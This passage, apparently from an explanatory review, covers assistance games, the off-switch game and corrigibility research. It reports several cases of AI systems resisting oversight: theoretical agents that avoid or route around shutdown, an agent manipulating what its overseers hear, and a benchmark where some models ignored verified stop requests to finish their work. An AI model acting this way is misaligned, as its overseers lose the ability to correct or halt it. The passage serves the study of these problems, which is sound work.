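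Fickinger and colleagues showed that a robot that learns from behaviour has this problem too. They simulated two people on a small grid, where a robot watched both and then maximised the reward that best explained their combined behaviour. The second person did best by behaving naturally when the two had similar tastes, but did better by taking a misleading route when their tastes conflicted.

They also used a theorem by the philosopher Allan Gibbard to show that this is hard to avoid. If people care much more about what the robot does later than about the demonstration itself, the only deterministic methods that give everyone a best strategy, whatever the others do, either let one person decide or allow just two outcomes. One way around this is to have people first do some of the work themselves and keep what they earn, so that a misleading demonstration reduces their earnings. In a second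 paper with the same main title, Fickinger, Critch and colleagues (2020) present a method of this kind that makes honesty the best strategy without letting one person decide or limiting the outcomes to two.

Language models face the same conflicts in offices. In *Multi-User Large Language Model Agents*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) define the agent's task as maximising a weighted sum of the users' utilities, subject to rules about authority and privacy. Somebody outside the model sets the weights. The interfaces they tested put everyone's messages into a single user role, which makes it easier for a model to mistake conflicting orders from two people for an unclear order from one. Nearly all of the 26 models followed instructions less accurately when users disagreed. GPT-5.6 Sol's accuracy fell from 94.2 to 86.8 per cent, and Claude Haiku 4.5's from 86 to 62 per cent.

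In these tests, a chief executive's order outranked an engineer's, so a high score means that a model followed the stated hierarchy, not that it found a fair compromise. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how such systems fail, describes whose interests come first as partly a question of governance. Yang and colleagues likewise don't recommend ranking people by seniority. They want an assistant's rules about authority to come from an explicit, auditable policy, and users to be able to contest the assistant's decisions.

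## Why uncertainty about the goal can make an agent defer

In the file example, asking the woman what she meant scored higher than any guess, because the assistant would learn her answer before acting. That calculation assumed she would give a single reliable reply. Assistance games extend the calculation to a whole interaction, in which a person and a machine both act and the machine keeps learning from what the person does.

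### A reward that only the person knows

Stuart Russell bases this approach on three principles, which Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) restate in *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities*:

1. The machine's only objective is to satisfy human preferences as fully as possible.
2. At the start, the machine is uncertain what those preferences are.
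3. Human behaviour is the ultimate source of information about them.

The formal definition comes from Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*. An assistance game consists of:

- a set of world states s;
- a set of actions for the person, aᴴ, and another for the machine, aᴿ;
- a rule T(s′ | s, aᴴ, aᴿ) for how likely each next state is;
- a set of possible reward parameters θ, and a reward function R(s, aᴴ, aᴿ; θ);
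- a prior over the starting state and θ, and a discount factor γ.

Chance picks the starting state and θ, and only the person sees θ. At each step both players act and see what the other did. The same reward counts for both, and the best pair of policies is the one that maximises its expected discounted sum. The machine never sees θ, so it keeps a belief b(θ), which it updates after each of the person's actions:

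new b(θ) ∝ b(θ) × P(aᴴ | s, θ).

This is the same update as in Bayesian inverse reinforcement learning, and the last factor is again the human model, but the machine uses the result differently. A robot that watches someone every morning can infer that she wants coffee, but it shouldn't make drinking coffee its own goal. In an assistance game, its objective is always her reward, and what it learns only helps it serve that objective better.

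Hadfield-Menell and colleagues proved that some optimal pair of policies depends only on the current state and the machine's belief, so the machine doesn't need to remember anything else about the past. They also reduced the two-player game to a planning problem for a single agent that can't observe everything relevant, known as a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP). POMDPs are still very hard to solve exactly.

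Alan Fern and colleagues had studied an assistant that infers a user's hidden goal, but they modelled the user as part of the environment. In an assistance game, the person also chooses her actions with the machine in mind, which gives her a reason to teach it. In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.49 to her and a staple 0.51. If she ignored the robot, she would make two staples, worth 1.02, and the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, worth 1.00, the robot makes 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, although the game doesn't reward teaching itself.

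### What a veto is worth

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this framework to a single decision. A robot could take an action worth U to a person. The person knows whether U is positive or negative, but the robot has only a probability distribution over U.

| The robot's choice | What happens | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Act at once, bypassing her | The action goes ahead regardless | E[U] |
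| Switch itself off | Nothing | 0 |
| Propose the action and wait | She allows it if U is positive, and otherwise switches the robot off | E[max(U, 0)] |

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least U and at least 0. Its average is therefore at least as high as the value of either alternative:

E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

If the robot thinks that U could be positive and could be negative, waiting is strictly better.

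Suppose the action is worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. Acting at once is worth 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 20 = 1. If the robot waits, the human stops the action whenever it would be worth −20, so waiting is worth 0.7 × 10 = 7. If the probability of +10 is 0.99, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 9.9. Waiting is still better, but the gain falls from 6 to 0.2, and a robot that is certain of the action's value gains nothing by waiting.

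The robot gains from waiting because her decision carries information about U. If lightning hit the switch half the time instead, waiting would be worth 0.5, half the value of acting at once. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that their proof closely follows a standard theorem that free information never has negative expected value. An earlier approach, which added a correction to the robot's utility function, could at best make a robot indifferent between disabling its switch and switching itself off. Uncertainty about U gives the robot a reason to leave the switch working.

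People also make mistakes. If she makes the wrong decision with probability p in either case, she allows the good action with probability 1 − p and the bad one with probability p. Waiting is then worth

0.7 × 10 × (1 − p) − 0.3 × 20 × p = 7 − 13p.

This is more than 1 if p is below 6/13 (about 46 per cent). The robot should therefore defer even to someone whose judgement is only slightly better than a coin toss, though different numbers can change or remove this margin.

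A fixed error rate is unrealistic, because people usually make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. Under the Boltzmann formula with β = 0.1, she would wrongly stop the good action about 27 per cent of the time but wrongly allow the bad one only 12 per cent of the time. Waiting would then be worth about 4.4. For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues derive a general formula:

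gain from waiting = σ² × (average sensitivity of her decision to U) − |μ| × P(she overrules the robot's best guess).

The first part is the value of the information in her decision. The second is what the robot would lose if she overruled it just as often but at random.

Making the robot less certain than its evidence justifies gives it a stronger reason to defer, but also makes it worse at choosing what to propose. In the calculations in *The Off-Switch Game*, the robot was most valuable when its uncertainty matched the correct posterior, and the loss in value from extra uncertainty grew with the number of actions it could choose from. An agent therefore needs calibrated probabilities to be both useful and correctable.

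Later work relaxed the assumptions about the person. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) solves the game for any belief and any pattern of irrationality, and finds that the robot's choice depends on only five statistics. Benavoli and colleagues let the robot learn the person's utilities from her stated preferences. The robot always stays under her supervision if she is fully rational, but if her rationality is limited, it does so only if it explicitly represents its uncertainty about her utilities. Standard reward models for language models don't represent this uncertainty, because they give each answer a single score.

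### The same posterior with and without further learning

An agent can start from a very good posterior and still have no reason to defer. Suppose developers infer the probabilities 0.7 and 0.3 and give the robot the average reward as its objective, which makes the action worth 1. The robot may correctly predict that the person will switch it off with probability 0.3, but under its new objective, being switched off only means losing an action worth 1.

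| | Robot with the averaged reward | Robot that keeps updating |
|---|---|---|
| Value of acting at once | 1 | 1 |
| Value of waiting | 0.7 × 1 = 0.7 | 0.7 × 10 = 7 |
| Choice | Act | Wait |

Both robots have the same information and make the same prediction about her, but they value the cases where she presses the switch differently. The updating robot values the action at −20 in those cases. Giving the other robot the most likely reward instead of the average makes matters worse, because it then compares 10 for acting with 7 for waiting.

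Rohin Shah and colleagues contrasted reward learning with assistance in *Benefits of Assistance over Reward Learning* (2020). In reward learning, one process infers a reward and another then maximises it, whereas in assistance a single agent does both and can choose actions to learn more about the reward. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues had proved in 2016 that if a robot learns in one phase and acts alone in the next, it should act on the average reward under its beliefs, so any remaining uncertainty has no effect on what it does.

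Early ideas about learning human values often had two phases. *Post-mortem-ing my earliest ML research paper, 7 years later* describes a naive plan to infer a reward function from a large record of human behaviour, such as the internet, and then train an AI to maximise it. The resulting agent would have had no reason to check with anyone, however good the inference was.

Shah's dissertation, *Extracting and Using Preference Information from the State of the World*, gives another reason not to treat an inferred goal as final. Shah infers people's preferences from how they have left their surroundings. For example, an unbroken vase on a table suggests that somebody took care not to break it. A robot that simply maximised the inferred reward would tend to leave everything as it was, because the inference assumes that people have already arranged things to their liking. Shah recommends using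 the inferred reward as a prior and updating it through further interaction.

To recognize the value of waiting, an agent has to judge each possible future by what it would believe once the person had responded, as Dewey's value learner does. A robot that revises its belief after every correction, but plans each step using its current average reward, would still calculate 0.7 for waiting and 1 for acting. It would therefore act first and learn from the complaint afterwards.

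### Goals taken from a world model

A world model can supply a fixed goal or one that updates as the user says more. Developers could ask the model once what the user wants, turn the answer into a reward function and train an agent on it, much as the systems that write reward code do. Or a scaffold like LawZero's could include the latest conversation in the context each time it queries the Predictor. LawZero's ban on retraining the Predictor on its own interactions doesn't prevent this updating, because a new reply from the user changes the context and therefore the answer.

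The wording of the goal also affects whether the agent defers. Suppose a user says "stop" before the agent buys her a ticket. If G is "a ticket at the lowest fare has been bought", her objection is just an obstacle to G. If G is "she has got what she had in mind", it is evidence that the planned purchase wouldn't achieve G.

Even with the better wording, Bengio's scoring rule gives the agent little reason to wait. It scores an action by the probability that it achieves the goal without causing harm. If the +10 outcome means success and the −20 outcome means harm, acting at once scores 0.7. Proposing the action and waiting also scores 0.7, because a veto prevents the harm but doesn't achieve the goal. A harmless failure scores no better than a harmful one, so if waiting reduced the chance of success even slightly, the agent would act at once.

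One remedy is to let the agent try again after a veto. If a second attempt succeeds half the time, waiting scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.85. The guardrail could also help, because it would block an immediate action with a 30 per cent chance of harm but could allow the proposal. A scaffold could also score outcomes by how good or bad they are, as the off-switch game does, but then someone has to supply those values. In each case, a designer also has to include asking and waiting among the actions the scaffold considers.

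### Building a house from an unseen plan

Researchers could once solve only small assistance games, usually with fewer than 20 possible goals. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. In a version of Minecraft, a person builds a house from a plan that the assistant can't see, on a grid of 11 by 10 by 10 positions with ten types of block. Both can place and break blocks. Each correct change earns one point and each incorrect change loses one. The assistant needs to know little about the plan to dig out the foundations once the person has marked their outline, but much more to help with decoration.

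Laidlaw and colleagues first trained an assistant with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, alongside a simulated person. The assistant could easily build a house when it had the plan, but built almost nothing without it. Early in training, most of its changes to the building were wrong, so it learned to leave the building alone. One attempted fix was to reward the assistant only for blocks it placed itself. Laidlaw and colleagues warn that this could be dangerous, because the assistant may earn more reward by stopping the person from placing blocks so that it can place them instead.

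The paper's own method, AssistanceZero, separates working out the goal from choosing actions. A neural network estimates the probability of each type of block at each position in the finished house, and also predicts the person's next action. A search procedure based on the one in the game-playing program AlphaZero then simulates sequences of actions. It calculates the reward for each simulated step using the beliefs the assistant would have after seeing the person's next action. An agent must do this to account for the value of waiting. With the same simulated person, AssistanceZero built 27 per cent of the house and reduced the person's actions from 200 to 158, compared with 7 per cent and a reduction to 191 for the best version of PPO.

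The assistant also needed a realistic human model. Laidlaw and colleagues recorded five people building houses in 18 sessions and compared eight models with the recordings. Models trained only to maximise reward, including one that approximates Boltzmann rationality, predicted people's actions poorly and built much too fast. Models that imitated the recordings predicted actions well but built too slowly. They finished at most 71 per cent of a house in 20 minutes, while people finished 95 per cent. The best compromise combined imitation with planning and finished about 91 per cent of a house.

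They used this combined model to compare AssistanceZero with two assistants trained in more familiar ways. One resembles code autocompletion and acts only when it confidently predicts what the person will do next. The other starts from the same network and learns to imitate an expert human assistant.

| Assistant | House completed | Simulated person's actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
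| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
| Autocompletion | 89.8% | 240 | 2.3% |
| Imitation of an expert | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

In a study with real people, each participant built the same house five times. After a practice round, they built it alone, with the imitation-trained assistant, with AssistanceZero and with a human expert, in random order. They rated the helpfulness of the imitation-trained assistant at 1.7 out of 5, AssistanceZero at 3.1 and the expert at 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were impressed by how AssistanceZero responded to corrections. In one case it had built the walls too high, and when the person broke one of the extra blocks, it removed the others.

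This is good evidence that an agent can act usefully while uncertain which of an enormous number of possible goals is the right one, and that it can generalise from a small correction. The comparison with ordinary training is weaker evidence, because the imitation-trained assistant learned from only about nine sessions with an expert, and Laidlaw and colleagues did not test full reinforcement learning from human feedback. The game also had no off switch, and the goal was always a house similar to those in training, with a reward the researchers could calculate exactly.

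Applying the method to language models would require replacing all of this. Laidlaw and colleagues suggest treating chat messages as actions, having one language model play a user whose task the assistant doesn't know, and having another judge at the end whether the assistant completed the task. The assistant would then have a reason to ask questions, and would gain nothing by just convincing the user that it had succeeded. The second advantage depends on the judge being hard to fool, and the graders described earlier often weren't. The earlier *Assistance with Large Language Models* trained GPT-3 to ask for clarification of vague questions before answering, but did so by having it imitate examples rather than by solving the game.

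Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues give the first provably efficient learning algorithms for assistance games that a person and an assistant play repeatedly, in *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games*. They measure how far the pair's performance falls short of the best joint policies the two could have followed, judged in hindsight.

### Letting one action settle the goal

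An agent can keep updating and still be impossible to correct in time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, show this with an example in which a person and a robot take turns adding blocks to a stack of two. Shape A needs two more blocks at the side, while shape B needs one at the side and one on top. Only the person knows which shape she wants, and each player has one block left to place.

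Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 0.2 for A and assumes that she builds as if she were alone. If she wants A, she must place her block at the side. If she wants B, she could start with either block, so she places it at the side half the time. When the robot sees a block at the side, its probability for A rises to

0.2 / (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5) = 1/3.

B is still more likely, so the robot puts its block on top and completes B. It would also have completed B if she had placed her block on top, so a person who wants A can't get it, whatever she does. This happens whenever the robot's initial probability for A is below 1/3, and assuming that she is more rational doesn't change this.

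Lazarski and Fernández Fisac's robot instead assumes that she chooses her block with the robot's reaction in mind. Someone who wants B does slightly better by starting on top, because that rules out A and makes the robot less likely to make a mistake. A block at the side must then mean A. The more rational the robot assumes she is, the closer its probability for A gets to 1 after it sees a block at the side, whatever that probability was at the start. The person can now get either shape, and Lazarski and Fernández Fisac call the robot corrigible in this sense.

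They prove that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible joint policy for the whole game if each goal has its own signalling action and signalling doesn't reduce the person's reward. An algorithm can check these conditions and find the policy in time proportional to the number of goals multiplied by the number of actions available to each player, which avoids the usual difficulty of solving a POMDP. Many real tasks won't meet the conditions, since an instruction such as "clear the old files" can be a natural choice for several goals.

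Lazarski and Fernández Fisac tested the method only in calculations on the block example, not with people. Critics of this kind of reasoning object that it depends heavily on whether people choose their actions as signals. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply that it gives people more control over the outcome even if the model of them is inaccurate. In the block example, however, a robot that expects signals can be wrong more often than a simpler one. If A is the goal 20 per cent of the time and people don't signal, the robot that expects signals misreads half of those who want B, so it builds the right shape only 60 per cent of the time. The simpler robot always builds B and is right 80 per cent of the time. If people do signal, the robot that expects signals is always right, while the simpler robot is still right 80 per cent of the time.

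## When the agent stops deferring

The robot in the off-switch game waits because it can learn something from the person's decision. This gives it a reason to wait only if it is still unsure what she wants, its beliefs about her are sound, she makes few mistakes, she knows at least as much about the action as it does, and it has no other way to learn her decision. If any of these conditions fails, the robot may stop deferring while still maximising its estimate of her reward, as its designers built it to do.

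### As the posterior narrows

In the earlier example, an action was worth +10 with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot did better by waiting for the person's decision if she decided wrongly less than 46 per cent of the time. Suppose it watches her for a month and its estimate of the probability of +10 rises to 0.99. Acting at once is now worth 0.99 × 10 − 0.01 × 20 = 9.7. If she errs with probability p, waiting is worth 9.9 − 10.1p, so the robot waits only if she errs less than about 2 per cent of the time.

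| Robot's probability that the action is good | Value of acting | Value of waiting if she never errs | Error rate above which it acts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 1 | 7 | 46% |
| 0.9 | 7 | 9 | 18% |
| 0.99 | 9.7 | 9.9 | 2% |
| 0.999 | 9.97 | 9.99 | 0.2% |

Once the robot is fairly confident, if its doubt falls tenfold, the highest human error rate at which it will still defer also falls about tenfold. Few people could achieve the error rate required in the last row.

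Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* describes an AI that is unsure which of three utility functions is right and believes that people know. The AI starts to maximize one of them, sees its programmers approach the shutdown button, and concludes that it has chosen wrongly. If the three differ enough, it prefers shutdown, since people will then pursue the right goal, even if less skilfully. But it would do better still to study people until it knows the right goal and then pursue that goal itself. Once it knows the goal, it has no reason to defer. If it can foresee this, it already has a reason to avoid shutdown, so that it can act on what it will learn.

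Making the AI's uncertainty permanent doesn't keep it deferring. If it can learn nothing from people's behaviour about which goal is right, it gains nothing by letting them decide. If no evidence could settle the question, the AI will act on the average of the remaining goals, like an agent with one fixed goal. An AI that couldn't tell whether paperclips or staples were the right goal could fill half the universe with each and expect to do better than people would.

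### Whether a well-informed agent is right to act

One reply is that an agent with correct beliefs about what people want should act on them, and that stopping it would only hurt the people it serves. The Arbital article partly agrees. If developers could write a prior that reliably led to the right goal, they could let the AI improve itself at any speed.

*Updated deference is not a strong argument*, an Alignment Forum post, defends the uncertainty approach against this objection but allows that the approach may have other serious problems. According to a comment on the post, the central issue is that uncertainty no longer makes the agent accept correction once it has used all the evidence, so the learning procedure has to give the right answer in the limit of infinite data. Many researchers consider this very difficult to achieve, and they wanted agents to accept correction so that safety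 wouldn't depend on achieving it.

The agent and its developers can disagree about whether it should wait, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose the agent is 99 per cent sure that its action is good, and the person errs 5 per cent of the time. By the agent's estimate, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting about 9.4, so it acts. Its developers think there is a 10 per cent chance that the learning procedure is flawed, in which case the action still has a 0.7 chance of being good and a 0.3 chance of being bad. For them, acting is worth 0.9 × 9.7 + 0.1 × 1 = 8.83, while waiting is worth about 9.09. They want the agent to wait, but it acts because its probabilities don't include their doubt about the procedure.

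An agent can also be uncertain about a detail of its goal rather than about whether the goal is right. To illustrate the dispute, *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) describes an AI that plans to cover the universe in paperclips of humanity's favourite colour. The AI isn't sure what the colour is, but finding out would not make it reconsider the paperclips.

In *The Veto Variable*, Clark (2026) tests the reply in a more favourable case, where the agent's goal is human welfare. Such an agent can't gain by eliminating humanity, because its goal depends on people. It may still gain by making its overseers less likely to intervene, for example by controlling what they hear. If the goal is the sum of everyone's welfare and the manipulation harms only the overseers, manipulating 20,000 of them in a world of 8.1 billion people lowers the total by at most about 2.5 millionths.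 The loss is much larger if the manipulation has to reach the wider public, or if welfare includes living under accountable institutions, because then it harms everyone.

Clark's argument assumes that the agent sees no benefit in being corrected. An agent that is certain of its goal may still expect people to catch errors in its plans, which gives it a reason to preserve their oversight. That reason weakens as the agent gets better at finding its own errors.

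### A sign error in the reward

If the agent's prior or its model of people is wrong, more evidence may never correct it. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows this with a small game. A robot can take a safe action worth 1, or a risky one that is equally likely to be worth 2 or −50, depending on the person's preferences. In 10 per cent of robots, a programmer's sign error turns the −50 into +54. A faulty robot therefore prefers the risky action whatever the person tells it and whatever it learns about her preferences.

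The person loses 50 in 5 per cent of games, which lowers the average by 2.5. Even if the person earned the maximum of 2 in every other game, the average would be −0.6. Adding a shutdown command doesn't help, because the faulty robot has no incentive to obey it.

Carey then hard-coded the robot to stop on command. The person can then always order the safe action and stop any robot that disobeys, which is worth 0.9 on average. But the faulty robot still has an incentive to keep running, so it takes a route on which nobody can give the command if one is available. Giving the robot a large reward for stopping makes robots without the fault stop too, and then nobody gains anything. Giving it exactly the reward it would expect from continuing works if avoiding the command slightly reduces its reward, but fails if avoiding the command brings a small benefit, such as spare parts from the switch.

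Carey concludes that developers need a small, verified shutdown module that the robot has no incentive to remove and that works even when the prior and the reward are wrong. In a scaffold like LawZero's, the shutdown command would be easy to write because the scaffold is ordinary code. It would be harder to ensure that the scaffold doesn't choose plans that stop people from using the command.

### People who give bad orders

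In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) studied a robot that receives an order at every step and decides whether to follow it. Their example is a self-driving car that should let its owner take over when it is going too fast in snow, but shouldn't let a child switch to manual driving by accident. They proved that the best possible robot obeys every order only if the person always gives the best order. With anyone else, a robot with a correct model gets more reward by sometimes disobeying. In their simulations, the robot became less obedient as it learned, until it followed only the orders that were best.

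Disobedience benefits the person when the robot's model is right. When the model lacked some features that she cared about, the robot disobeyed too often and could do worse than one that always obeyed. When the model included irrelevant extra features, the robot obeyed more often and still did better than one that always obeyed. Milli and colleagues therefore recommend erring towards a more complex model.

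They also tested a way to detect missing features. The robot obeys the first ten orders and checks how often its model can explain each order taken alone. If the model explains too few of them, the robot keeps obeying. The check improved the results of robots with missing features and did not hurt the others. But Carey describes a robot that would pass the check and still fail, because it can't distinguish a good action from a bad one and records both as the same action. It predicts the person's choices perfectly, then carries out the bad version every time. If the good action is shutting down, the robot always ignores the shutdown command.

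Developers can also make people look less reliable than they are. The comparisons used to train reward models usually don't let people say that two answers can't be compared. Benavoli and colleagues prove that someone forced to choose between such answers will appear irrational, because she may choose differently on another day. A robot that treats these reversals as mistakes has less reason to defer to her.

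### An assistant that knows more than the user

The off-switch game assumes the person knows everything relevant that the robot knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption. In its main example, a user wants to delete some files. Only she knows whether her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, and only the assistant knows whether the deletion code is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

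| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

If the assistant always asks, the user can't tell whether its code is legacy or modern. Running the code is worth −1 on average on version 1.0 and +2 on version 2.0, so she refuses on the first and agrees on the second, for an overall average of 1. If the assistant instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, she can infer from a question that the code is modern, and the average rises to 1.75. So the assistant serves a perfectly rational user best by not asking her half the time.

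Giving the user more information can make the assistant defer less. In one variant, the version number can be 1.0, 1.1 or 2.0. The best assistant always asks if the user sees only the first digit, but if she sees the full number, it asks about one type of code and runs the other without asking. Garber and colleagues found equally surprising effects when they gave the assistant less information or let it send more messages.

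An assistant that can tell the user everything it has observed can always defer without loss. Telling the user everything is easy with two types of code, but an agent with a general world model may know far more than it could explain in a reasonable time. *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023) lists conditions under which an assistance-game agent shuts down when it should, including that the agent knows what the person has observed and that the person never requests shutdown when it isn't needed.

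### Learning her verdict without the switch

Garber and colleagues also prove the converse. If the user can tell the assistant everything she observes, at least one optimal joint policy has the assistant never defer. In the original off-switch example, if the robot learns the human's verdict in advance and acts on it, the result is worth 7, the same as waiting. If waiting reduces the payoff even slightly, the robot prefers to act without waiting.

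A good world model makes this more likely, because the agent can predict her answer instead of asking. Suppose she never errs, but interrupting her lowers the payoff by 1, so waiting is worth 7 − 1 = 6. If the agent can predict her verdict with 5 per cent error, acting on the prediction is worth 7 − 13 × 0.05 = 6.35, so it doesn't ask, and she gets no chance to correct the prediction.

Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, is more optimistic that evidence can give an agent reason to stop. An urgent shutdown request is a credible sign that continuing could be catastrophic, so an agent that cares about human preferences should become much more willing to stop. Thorstad argues that theorems predicting resistance often leave this out. The point is fair for agents that interpret the request correctly, but people most need the switch when an agent misinterprets the request, as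 Carey's faulty robot does.

Current agents usually stop when told to. *ShutdownMod* (Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues, 2026) inserted shutdown requests into recorded coding and terminal sessions and gave seven models a tool to check that each request came from the authorised operator. Across three sets of sessions, the models failed to comply in 0.8, 3.6 and 1.4 per cent of tests. Qwen 3.8 27B had the highest failure rate, 11.7 per cent on terminal tasks. In sessions from real developers, 61 per cent of the failures came after the model had verified the request. Some models wrote that they wanted to finish or submit their work first.

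Without the tool, Qwen's failure rate on terminal tasks rose to 47.5 per cent, and Claude Fable 5's rose from 0 to 23 per cent. Biyani and colleagues also hid fake stop requests in files that the models read. Gemini 3.1 Pro stopped for 26 of the 32 requests, and Fable 5 stopped for one. A stop request is good evidence only if the agent can tell who sent it. The experiment shows that an agent can accept a request as genuine and still put its task first. It doesn't test the off-switch theorem, because these models don't calculate an explicit posterior over goals.

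### A price for acting without approval

Developers can give an agent a reason to defer that doesn't depend on uncertainty, most simply a penalty for acting without approval. With probabilities of 0.99 and 0.01 and a person who errs 10 per cent of the time, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting 8.89, so a penalty of 1 makes the agent wait. If the stakes are a hundred times higher, acting is worth 81 more than waiting, and the same penalty is too small. Developers therefore have to know the highest possible stakes or forbid the agent from ever overriding people. Clark similarly distinguishes treating autonomy as one consideration to weigh against others from treating it as a constraint that no benefit can outweigh. A strict constraint stops the agent from overriding someone even when doing so would help, as with the child in the car.

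Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, limits the task reward so that a finite penalty is always large enough. The agent has five objectives, in descending order of weight:

1. wait for approval;
2. keep the off switch working;
3. tell the truth;
4. avoid irreversible effects;
5. do the task.

If the task is worth between −20 and +20, weights of 83, 43, 42, 41 and 1 can satisfy Nayebi's conditions. Acting without approval then loses 166 points compared with waiting, and the agent could gain at most 165 on truthfulness, reversibility and the task combined. So the agent waits regardless of how confident it is, how often the person errs, or what each of them knows.

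The drawback is that the agent defers even when it is right and the human is wrong. Nayebi also proves that deference alone doesn't make an agent beneficial, since a careless person can approve harmful actions. The guarantee of benefit depends on a vigilant overseer who stops the agent whenever stopping looks better. Developers also have to measure all five objectives accurately, and a sign error in the first objective would be as bad as the one in Carey's game.

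A second theorem extends the guarantee to many steps and to copies the agent creates, and allows for small errors in what the agent has learned. Its conditions are very restrictive because every safety margin must exceed a quantity that grows with the discount factor γ. Some algebra shows that this is possible only if γ is below 1/11. The agent must therefore value a reward one step ahead at less than an eleventh of the same reward now, which would make long tasks almost worthless to it.

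Benavoli and colleagues also put the shutdown instruction first, but they make its priority absolute, so no amount of task value can outweigh it. They point out that the agent's preference about shutdown has to depend on the instruction. It must prefer stopping when the person says "shut down" and continuing when she says the opposite, which is hard to learn from ordinary preference data.

### Preferences that ignore how long the agent runs

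Another design removes the agent's reason to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes a proof by the philosopher Elliott Thornley that, under standard assumptions about rational choice, an agent will try to prevent shutdown if it expects to prefer the results of staying on, and will try to cause shutdown if it prefers the results of that. Thornley proposes giving the agent incomplete preferences, so that it can prefer one hour-long run to another but has no preference between an hour-long run and a five-minute one.

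Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small reinforcement-learning agents to behave this way in grid worlds, where they collected coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. The training rewarded the agents for choosing short and long games equally often and for collecting as many coins as possible in each game. According to Thorstad, the agents came close to the best possible score on both.

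The agents give up whatever a longer run would have achieved. If a short game offers one coin and a long one offers 100, an ordinary agent takes the long game and collects 100. An agent trained this way averages 50.5 coins. It still scores perfectly on Cullen's measure of usefulness, because that measure compares each game only with the best result for its length. The loss has no upper limit, because the long game could offer any number of coins. Thorstad therefore wants better evidence that agents would resist shutdown in catastrophic situations before developers accept this loss.

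## When the inferred goal is wrong

If an agent's model of humans is wrong, more evidence can make the agent more confident in the wrong goal, and a faster computer only lets it reach that mistaken conclusion sooner.

### Twenty choices made out of habit

Suppose a booking site preselects a flexible fare, which costs more than the basic fare but allows changes. A woman prefers the basic fare, but she usually clicks through without looking. Over 20 bookings, she keeps the flexible fare 14 times and switches 6 times. An agent watching her starts by giving equal probability to two possible goals, one in which the flexible fare is worth one unit more to her than the basic fare and one in which it is worth one unit less. The agent's model of her assumes Boltzmann rationality with β = 3 and leaves out habit.

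She made eight more flexible bookings than basic ones, and each of the eight multiplies the odds by e³. The agent therefore puts the odds at e²⁴, or about 26 billion to one, in favor of a goal she doesn't have. Ten times as many bookings in the same proportion would give e²⁴⁰. At these odds, the agent would estimate almost no benefit from asking her. If it counted each complaint as one basic booking, she would have to complain eight times to bring the odds from e²⁴ back to even.

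The bookings did contain a warning that neither hypothesis fit well. Someone who wanted flexible fares and had a β of 3 would book the wrong fare about 5 per cent of the time, and would make six or more such mistakes in only about one of every 4,000 sets of 20 bookings. Bayes' rule doesn't detect this poor fit, because it only compares the hypotheses on its list, and the other one fits even worse. Developers would need a separate check for whether any hypothesis fits, like the one Milli and colleagues gave to robots that receive orders.

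Re-estimating β doesn't solve the problem. The value that best fits 14 defaults out of 20 is about 0.85, which still gives odds of about 880 to one for the wrong goal. Whatever the value of β, the formula assumes that she picks the better option more often than the worse one, but out of habit she picks the worse one more often.

The agent could instead add to its list the hypothesis that she acts from habit, keeping the default 70 per cent of the time whatever she wants. This fits the bookings about 860 times better than a wish for flexibility with β = 3. Even if habit starts with a probability of 1 per cent, it rises to about 95 per cent, and the probability that she wants the flexible fare falls to about 53 per cent, so the agent is no longer badly wrong but has learned almost nothing about what she wants.

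*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (2026) proves that this difficulty is general. In its model, the log-odds of choosing one option over another are

attention × (difference in reward) + pull of the default.

If she keeps the flexible fare 70 per cent of the time, her log-odds of keeping it are 0.85. With attention set to 1, she might value that fare 0.85 units more and feel no pull from the default, or value it one unit less and feel a pull of 1.85. Both explanations fit her choices exactly, as does any other reward paired with a suitable pull. More choices of the same kind, a larger reward model or a Bayesian prior can't by themselves recover what she would choose on reflection.

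An experiment can distinguish the two explanations. If the site preselects the basic fare, she should still book the flexible one 70 per cent of the time under the first explanation, but keep the basic one about 95 per cent of the time under the second. *From Observation to Intervention* (2026) describes a similar ambiguity, in which a biased user in one environment behaves exactly like an unbiased user in a rescaled one. But the experiment works only if changing the default leaves her wishes unchanged, which the agent has to assume.

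### The same behaviour from opposite goals

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that no amount of observation can replace assumptions of this kind. They model a person as a reward function R and a planner p, the decision process that turns R into behaviour. An observer sees only the behaviour, p(R). They assume the observer already knows what the person would do in every possible situation, so more data can't help.

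Suppose a woman usually takes short flights. At least four pairs explain everything she does.

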